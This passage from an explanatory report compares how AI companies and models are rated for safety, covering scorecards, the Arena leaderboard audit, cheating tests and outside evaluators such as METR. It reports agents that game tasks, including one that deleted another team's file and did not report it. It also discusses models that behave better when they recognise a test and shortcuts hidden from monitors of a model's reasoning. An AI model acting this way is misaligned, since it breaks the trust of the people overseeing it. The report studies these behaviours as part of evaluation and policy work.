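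Companies can also change their promises quickly. The assessment covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to Nong, Anthropic promised in an earlier version to pause on its own if certain safeguard thresholds were crossed, but under the new version it will consider pausing only if its competitors also pause.

### More points for companies that take part

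University researchers, including several at Stanford, produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large AI model that can serve many purposes. The index awards one point for each of 100 disclosures, on subjects such as training data, energy use and how a company enforces its rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the three editions.

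| Edition | Companies rated | Companies that wrote their own reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 | 40.69 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the questions and the group of companies was different. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and many of the revised ones were stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it trained for. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

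Scores depended heavily on how much effort companies put in. The three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all wrote their own reports, and the three lowest (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) did not. The researchers then sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and the companies' replies raised the average by 9.71 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19.

Part of this is probably selection, since an open company has more reason to take part. Anthropic did not write a report and still disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, and more. But companies that leave the search to others can also fail to get credit for information they have published. The researchers used an AI agent to repeat their search on six companies. It found relevant material they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed material they had found on eight. They used both sets of findings.

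The scoring was fairly consistent. Two researchers independently judged every indicator for every company and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies averaged about 31 points before they replied, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree only about 57% of the time.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very high one. Another, simpler explanation is that a company that keeps its training data and computing power secret can't score much above 66, however open it is about everything else. The index gives 34 points for information about how a company built its model, and Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three at most.

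Companies have more freedom to decline this rating than the other two. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and 16 did not write a report. The researchers rated six of those anyway because of their importance and left out the other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The published method mentions no payments from the companies. The researchers disclose that their colleague Kevin Klyman began a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final.

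### Better documents without better safety

Companies can game each scorecard's criteria in a different way. A company that truthfully fills in the transparency researchers' form becomes more transparent, which is what the index measures. But readers may mistake transparency for safety, since a company could earn points by fully describing weak precautions. On some indicators, it can also earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

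Safety frameworks are easier to game. A company's lawyer could quickly raise its score by replacing "may" with "will" throughout the document. California's SB 53 makes such edits riskier, because large developers now face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. But the law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

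The Future of Life Institute publishes advice to each company on how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Gartner bars its analysts from giving such advice, but the institute's is free and public, so every company gets the same benefit. It is unclear whether following the advice would make anyone safer.

Some recommendations would be hard to fake and seem to require considerable effort. OpenAI would have to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic would have to restore its promise to pause. Others, such as the advice that DeepSeek publish a safety framework and publicise a whistleblower policy, mostly require a document. A published policy can help if employees rely on it or regulators enforce it, but a company could copy one from a competitor and change nothing else. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and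 has to assume that official reports are true.

### How far the scorecards agree

Readers have more reason to trust a result that several raters reach by different methods. All three scorecards cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or its DeepMind division, Meta and xAI, and all three rank xAI last of the five. The institute and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They differ only on the order of the next two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 would be perfect agreement). The transparency index ranks Google ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI ahead of Meta.

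Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the scorecards are not independent of each other. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, and SaferAI gave it the underlying evidence. The institute's reviewers still graded Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's, while SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead. SaferAI would have put Google DeepMind ahead if it had scored the company one step higher, at 50% instead of 25%, on three criteria of average weight. Some companies had also updated their frameworks before the institute's reviewers saw them.

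A third rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counts. Stelling's team read only the frameworks. Meta's framework describes threats in more detail, while Google DeepMind's leaves the company more discretion. The other raters also consider research and reports on individual models.

The raters agree less about lower-ranked companies. DeepSeek got a failing grade in the institute's index but finished in the middle group for transparency. A score also means little by itself. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, and the institute's panel gave the framework's successor a B−. Most readers would take these as very different judgements.

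### Whether companies changed what they do

The transparency index has the clearest evidence of an effect on conduct. In 2024, companies' reports included previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The companies wrote those reports for the index, so it is very likely why they disclosed the information then. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. The effect weakened within a year, when the number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 to 7.

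Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had answered it, after little initial interest. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies had answered for the previous edition, so the number did not grow in 2026, and xAI stopped answering. Participation shows that companies care about the rating, but they could care without changing how they build models.

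Whistleblowing policies provide a more specific test. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and had done so only after journalists revealed restrictive clauses about criticising the company. A year later, Anthropic had published its full policy too, and OpenAI had expanded its own from three pages to 13, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, had sent OpenAI's leaders a critique that drew on data from the institute's index. AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five most critical.

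The new policy includes some useful provisions for employees, such as a reply within two business days and later checks for retaliation. But OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the critique. The policy also refers to SB 53, which has required large developers to protect whistleblowers since January 2026. The index may have added some pressure, but OpenAI had good reason to make many of these changes anyway.

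Companies have moved the other way on the most costly commitments. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI now make a pause depend partly on what competitors do. Tegmark told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped, because a company that stopped alone would lose its business to the others. A lower grade is a small penalty by comparison, and Anthropic stayed first in the index after weakening its promise.

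## Leaderboards, safety tests and outside evaluators of AI models

Ratings that test models directly should be harder to game than scorecards built from documents, because changing how a model behaves takes much more work than rewriting a safety framework, which a company can do in a day. Arena, the best-known of these ratings, ranks models by how much people like their answers and does not measure safety. But it is the closest parallel in AI to a laboratory that takes fees from the vendors it tests, and outsiders have audited it in unusual detail.

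### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Voters can't favour a famous company because they don't know who made which model. They also choose their own questions, so a developer can't prepare a model for a fixed list.

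Arena scores AI models with the Bradley-Terry method because counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The method gives every AI model a strength and assumes that a model with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If three models have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the first should beat the second 67% of the time, and the second should beat the third equally often. The first should beat the third 80% of the time, even if Arena has never paired them. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all its votes and converts them to points. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

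### The audit of Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models and thought Arena showed them to voters too rarely. They disclose this interest, and much of their data is public.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Arena let some developers enter several unnamed versions of a model at once and publish only one score. Between January and March 2025, the paper counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had 43 when versions on Arena's separate image leaderboard were included. The paper found none from academic laboratories and suggests that only certain developers knew private testing was possible.

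To see how much publishing only the best score could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, but a developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places. By the arithmetic of rating shopping, picking the highest score from 27 identical entries would add about 20 points. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the advantage, but its figures are inconsistent (100 points from 10 versions, but 50 points from 20), so the real entries are better evidence.

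Developers can also study the questions Arena's voters ask. A developer that hosts its own model receives every question voters send to that model, while one whose model is hosted elsewhere may be able to request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of votes, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. Some questions also recur, with 7.3% of those asked in December 2024 appearing word for word the next month.

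The researchers then trained three versions of a small model, which differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with an OpenAI model as the judge.

| Share of training material from Arena | Wins against a Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
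| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. General knowledge did not improve, so the gain looks like criteria gaming, though a model can become better at conversation without learning more facts. The experiment used a small model and an automated judge, and it doesn't show that any company trained on Arena's data in this way.

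Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that conditions stay the same, but the share of Arena's questions in Russian had risen from 1% to 15.7% in 20 months. A retired model that was good at Russian would never get credit for it. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the ranking of the others.

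### Arena's reply and its rules

Arena's organisers replied that the paper contained factual errors. They argued that a developer who enters fewer models than a competitor is not being treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because the public can't try them. But they agreed to change how they choose which models to show.

Their argument about unreleased models is partly right. If the winning version was only lucky, new votes after its release will gradually lower its score. If voters really prefer it, its high score accurately measures their preference. But the launch announcement uses the early score, and a developer with 27 attempts has far more chances to find what voters like than a developer with one.

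The published score must also belong to the model that customers get. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena score for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. This resembles the antivirus cases of 2015, except that Meta's announcement said the version was experimental. Arena said it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently, and revised its rules to make evaluations fairer and easier to reproduce.

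Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. They also asked it to retire proprietary and open models at equal rates and to list every model it removes.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the list

Arena became a company in April 2025 and began selling AI Evaluations that September. Developers and other businesses pay for this detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to their models. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), annualised revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, and customers pay only for what they use, so actual yearly income could be quite different. Arena evaluates models for companies including OpenAI,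 Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to The Information.

Arena relies more on money from the companies it rates than Gartner does, as Gartner gets most of its subscription income from technology buyers. Developers quote Arena's rankings when they launch models. The only other crowdsourced start-up of this kind, Yupp, closed in March 2026.

The voting is a safeguard, because Arena can't sell a higher position directly without falsifying votes or changing how it counts them. It has published its scoring code and some of its votes, which let outsiders audit it. Its founders have also promised that the leaderboard will never favour any provider. A customer can still buy a better understanding of what voters like, much as Gartner's clients buy conversations with analysts. That knowledge may lead to more helpful answers or merely more agreeable ones, and either would raise the score. Singh and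 colleagues finished their audit before the paid service began, so they could not test whether its customers climb the ranking.

### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of safety tests on 1 December 2026. Its "reward hacking" test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

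| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are eight of the 20 models in the test. The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The choice of a single scenario could therefore explain the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, but not the gap between either one and Grok 4.7. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name alone would be little help to a buyer.

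Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* states that the company's own researchers write the tests, run each new release on them and publish every result. Publishing every result prevents rating shopping, and keeping the test questions private makes it harder to train on them. However, as with Arena, a developer that runs its own model receives the questions and could in principle keep them.

Some of Gray Swan's other tests use attacks from outside the company. It has paid more than $1 million in prizes in public competitions where people try to make unnamed models break their rules. Vendors could prepare for MITRE's tests because the list of attacks was fixed, and using new attacks reduces this problem. On the tracker, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about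 an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Gray Swan has conflicts of interest as a rater. It sells AI security products and testing, and has worked with several of the developers it rates. One of its founders, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The tracker has an independence policy, and nothing public suggests that these ties changed any scores. Anthropic's models also did well. But the tracker's changelog entry for 2 December credits Meta on the cheating test, which suggests that Meta contributed to it in some way. The same entry adds a result for a version of a Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to be rating its own product.

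The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured cheating. It counts a model as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of a task or breaks the rules. An automated monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and AISI checks the monitor against examples that people have identified. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as lower limits. AISI's definition of cheating differs slightly from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

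*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Research at Anthropic in August gives this view some support. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), it found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high cheating score is stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, since a model could follow the rules of a file-storage task and still fail in a situation nobody has tested.

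### Grades from an industry consortium

The industry consortium MLCommons launched AILuminate, a safety benchmark, in December 2024. The benchmark measures how a model responds to individual requests covering 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons releases some questions for practice and keeps a separate set for the official test. It grades each model on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing it with reference models. A Good model gives roughly as many unacceptable answers as the reference, and a Very Good one gives fewer than half as many. An Excellent model gives fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand.

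AILuminate's practice questions give every developer the same chance to prepare, and its hidden set should expose a model that has learned only the practice questions. The broad grades also discourage readers from treating tiny differences as meaningful. But the grades are relative to reference models, so if those models are all poor, a model graded Good may be poor too. MLCommons' members include some of the companies whose models it grades, which raises the same question the US Department of Justice asked about the antivirus standards body, whether one group has too much say over the rules. Because AILuminate scores only answers to requests, it wouldn't catch an agent that replies politely while deleting another team's files.

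### When a model recognises the test

Qihoo altered its test copies deliberately, but an AI model may behave differently in a test without its developer intending it. Tests often have telltale features, such as invented companies or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat. If training rewards good behaviour in situations with these features, a model may learn to behave well mainly when they are present.

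A ranking could be reversed if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose one model cheats in 30% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and never cheats in those, while another cheats in 5% of tasks whether or not they are tests. The first would cheat in 3% of tests and the second in 5%, although the first would cheat six times as often in real tasks. Repeating the test would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

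Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

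A measure of good behaviour can also improve when the behaviour itself does not. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts or only to stop mentioning them. A rater that relied on the written reasoning would report an improvement either way, although in the second case the model would have become harder to monitor.

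Most test scores depend on more than what a model writes. Gray Swan's definition of cheating concerns what agents do, so a model can't lower its score just by not mentioning the cheating. Still, a rater who sees only the finished model can't know whether its developer applied such a penalty, though someone with access to the training records could find out.

### Letting evaluators in

Several companies now give outside evaluators some of this access. METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, has worked with these companies under terms that varied a good deal during 2026.

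METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on private reports about several companies, and those companies approved which non-public information it could include. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Two reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments followed in the autumn.

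| METR's work | What METR could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Report on several companies, early 2026 | Their most capable internal models, raw reasoning and other non-public information | Approved which non-public information METR disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Had to approve the post |
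| Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review |
| Anthropic's assessment of automated research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information |

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights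 to publish.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early models since GPT-4. It describes this work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular ability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, cyberattacks and the model's ability to work alone on long tasks. An evaluator asked to test one subject may not be allowed to pursue a problem that leads outside it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

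The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets a stricter standard. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own privileged employees and to keep full editorial control. Companies could redact only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy, and could not retaliate over an unflattering conclusion. Some signatories run organisations that do this work, so they would benefit from better terms, as would readers of the evaluations.

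### Payment without an invoice

METR takes no money from AI companies for its assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access, and tokens that cover the cost of running their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without a company's support.

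Losing access to developers' models would be harder for METR. It lists 15 evaluations of models or groups of models since 2023, and it did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The three without company involvement were of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. METR could still test other companies' models after release through their paid public services, but it wouldn't see internal models or training records.

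Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses it, but had not done any paid evaluations by 3 November 2026. However, its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted personal donations. Few raters in either industry disclose their financial dependence so precisely. The donors cannot control what Transluce publishes, but many AI employees hold shares in their company, and an evaluator might worry about losing more than a third of its income.

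An evaluator can also have business ties to the company it assesses. The consultancy Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its models. The open letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

Critics also point to personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its employees would fail the independence rules for accountants. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been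 attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, where many people worry about AI.

An evaluator might be lenient because of friendships with a company's staff, or harsh because of a strong belief that AI is dangerous. Few people have the necessary skills and no ties to the companies or the movement.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on for access. It examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July.

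The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or how it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Access to examples missing from the public version made their rating harsher, because those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than readers of the public version would have concluded.

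Anthropic could veto the review but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback changed only minor points of wording and method, not the conclusions. Anthropic had announced METR's broader access five days earlier, when it had probably already seen the criticism. That is evidence that Anthropic didn't retaliate, at least in this case. But the review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so METR couldn't look for problems that Anthropic had not written down.

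One published critical review doesn't show whether a company would allow a more damaging one. A veto also makes the published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't count the ones the company blocked. If a company allowed nine mild criticisms and blocked one severe one, outsiders would see only the nine, and the company would appear to tolerate all criticism.

METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had better terms and was also partly critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether redactions had affected anything important to its findings, so readers could at least know if something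 important was missing.

The British Parliament's business committee asked Anthropic about redactions in a related METR report. The report found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to hand over the full text, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can yet recheck that work in the way engineers could recheck the auditors in Gujarat.

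## Design features that would keep AI safety ratings informative

A rater that takes no money from AI companies can still give a high score to a model that its developer has prepared for the test. Keeping the test secret makes preparation harder, but readers still learn nothing about developers that refuse to be tested. Raters therefore need several protections, some of which conflict.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these features in a plan for outside audits of the companies with the most capable models. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers would also gain from more demand for it.

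### Who pays the rater and who chooses it

A company that hires its own rater can replace it with a more lenient one. To prevent this, companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign each company a rater and pay the rater a set fee from the fund. The strongest evidence for this approach is the Gujarat experiment, but that experiment also included repeat measurements and pay for accuracy, so a fund alone might achieve much less.

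Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first contributors together. If the Forum also chose the raters, a lenient rater could still expect more work than a strict one, so someone outside the industry would have to assign the raters.

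Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and large business customers. Insurers have good reason to want accurate ratings because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they may not cover the most extreme harms. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular arrangement because there is little evidence about most of them, but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

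Raters paid a set fee earn the same for careless work as for careful work, so someone has to check them. If a second team repeated one audit in five, the total cost would rise by about 20%. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body like the one that has inspected American companies' financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The new body could repeat audits and withdraw the credentials of auditors who do poor work.

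The main practical objection to assigning raters is that few people can do the job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people to assess the most advanced AI. A random draw might send experts on deception to assess the risk of biological weapons. The independent body could limit the draw to teams with the right skills, but if only two teams qualify, each will expect to rate the same company again.

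A rater that also sells advice has another reason to please a company, and may end up grading its own recommendations. SaferAI was in this position when it scored the framework it had helped G42 write. The simplest rule is that a rater may publish advice for everyone but may not privately advise a company it rates. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the evidence for changing who pays. The NetScout emails show that Gartner's analysts helped sell advice to vendors they rated, but no court found that this had changed a rating.

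Banning evaluators from giving developers any advice could make models less safe, because an evaluator who discovers how to make a model help with a weapon should explain the problem to the developer. Another organisation could then design the fix, so that evaluators don't grade their own work.

Brundage and colleagues propose several further rules on independence:

- Everyone on an audit discloses any shares they hold in the company, and lead auditors hold none directly.
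- Audit firms keep audits separate from consulting and publish their financial and advisory ties.
- People who move between a company and an auditor, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period before taking on work that would create a conflict.
- No single client provides so much of an auditor's income that the auditor can't afford to lose it.

Other professions often limit the fees an auditor can receive from one client to 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual total. An auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% from each, so Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit. Because long cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, partly because a lead auditor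 could become a front for the former employee.

### Covering reluctant and small companies

If companies can decline a rating, those that expect to do badly may opt out, as some vendors may have done with MITRE's tests. An AI rater can avoid much of this problem by covering every company above a stated size, using public documents and models that customers can buy.

The rater then has to decide how to score missing information. Suppose a company supplies evidence on criteria worth 60 of 100 points and earns 45 of them. Its true score could be anywhere from 45 to 85. Publishing only the 45 gives companies a reason to answer, but readers may take silence as proof of bad practice. Publishing both ends of the range is fairer and still shows how much the company has withheld. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors go further and draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access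 without a good reason.

A rater that works without a company's help can make mistakes, as NSS Labs did when it misconfigured CrowdStrike's product. It also can't examine unreleased models unless the company grants access or the law requires it to.

An easy test doesn't distinguish between companies, but if participation is voluntary, a harder one may drive away all but the strongest. A rater could offer a basic test to everyone and a harder one to volunteers, and publish which companies declined each test. Making the tests compulsory would solve the problem more completely, because companies couldn't avoid a hard test by withdrawing.

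Compulsory coverage also makes the price of an audit more important for small developers. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is 15% to 30% of revenue for a company earning $2 million a year, but at most 0.12% for one earning $500 million. Under a levy of 0.1% of revenue, the smaller company would pay $2,000 and the larger one $500,000. Large companies would object to paying for their competitors' audits, although they also suffer when a competitor's accident damages trust in the whole industry.

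Small companies that pay lower fees should not get easier tests. A small company can build a specialised model that is dangerous in one field, and a buyer who sees the same grade on two products will assume that both met the same standard.

### Tests that are hard to prepare for

A rater can make preparing for its tests less useful by keeping its questions secret and replacing some of them in each round. It needs to reuse others to compare scores over time. It also needs to test the version the public uses, rather than a special version like those Qihoo and Meta submitted.

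Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer receives every question. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, bars companies that sign it from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's questions and answers without permission. Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the test.

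A rater can check that it received the public version of a model by asking some of the same questions through ordinary customer accounts. Developers' terms of use may forbid this testing, so Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Even with these precautions, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

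Testing only the public version would also miss some serious risks. A developer may use a more capable model internally, or supply a particular customer with a version that has fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit covers the best-behaved system and overlooks riskier ones. Buyers mainly need to know about the product on sale, but regulators also need to know what the model can do without its safeguards.

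To counter rating shopping, the rater could register each official test beforehand, recording the date, the exact model version and who requested the test. It would later publish the result or the reason it stopped the test. This would have exposed the private entries on Arena. Brundage and colleagues also recommend registering the questions to be answered, the measures and the criteria for success before any results are known. That would prevent a rater from adjusting its weights after seeing who is winning, as Gartner's analysts did in 2013.

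A public register could reveal products before launch, so the rater could seal each entry until the model's release or for a fixed period. A more serious problem is that developers can privately run as many unregistered tests as they like. But if the official questions are secret, developers can only roughly estimate their official score from these tests, and they can't publish their best result as the rater's.

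### Reasons, corrections and advertising

When a rater publishes its evidence and reasons for each criterion, the rated company can find mistakes and readers can judge whether the score makes sense. SaferAI's assessment shows that this is practical, though few people will read such long explanations in full.

Graders who give reasons for their scores may still disagree. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria, including whether a framework would keep risks acceptable and how likely the company is to follow it. They warn that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that scores may be inconsistent. One of their suggestions is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons, and can then change their grades. Publishing the grades from before and after the discussion would show readers how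 much the experts disagreed at first.

Publishing the reasons for a rating helps companies learn what raters look for, but keeping test questions secret makes it hard for outsiders to judge the quality of the test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default, so that others can assess an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. According to AISI's summary of the Canadian position, evaluators should still withhold sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or cyberattacks, to prevent misuse and keep the test out of models' training data.

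A rater can ease this conflict by setting different disclosure rules for different kinds of information. It can publish its criteria, weights, methods and margins of error immediately, and most test questions once it stops using them. An independent reviewer can inspect the current questions in private. The most dangerous material would never be published, so readers would have to trust the reviewer's judgement of it.

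Companies need a chance to correct factual errors before a rating is published, because a correction as late as NSS Labs' is of little use to buyers. A rater could give each company ten working days to send corrections and evidence, then publish the rating even if the company disagrees with it. Brundage and colleagues would include the company's objections, and how the auditors dealt with them, in the audit record where appropriate.

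This process is likely to raise scores, as it did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because companies have no reason to report that their scores are too high. Many of the corrections may be justified, but nobody looks equally hard for mistakes in the companies' favour. To find those mistakes, the rater could have a second team recheck a random sample of the points awarded.

Companies also have legitimate secrets, but an unlimited right to redact them from a rater's report would amount to a veto over its findings. A rater could require the company to mark every redaction and, as METR did in its second review of Anthropic, keep the right to say whether the redacted material affected the rater's conclusions.

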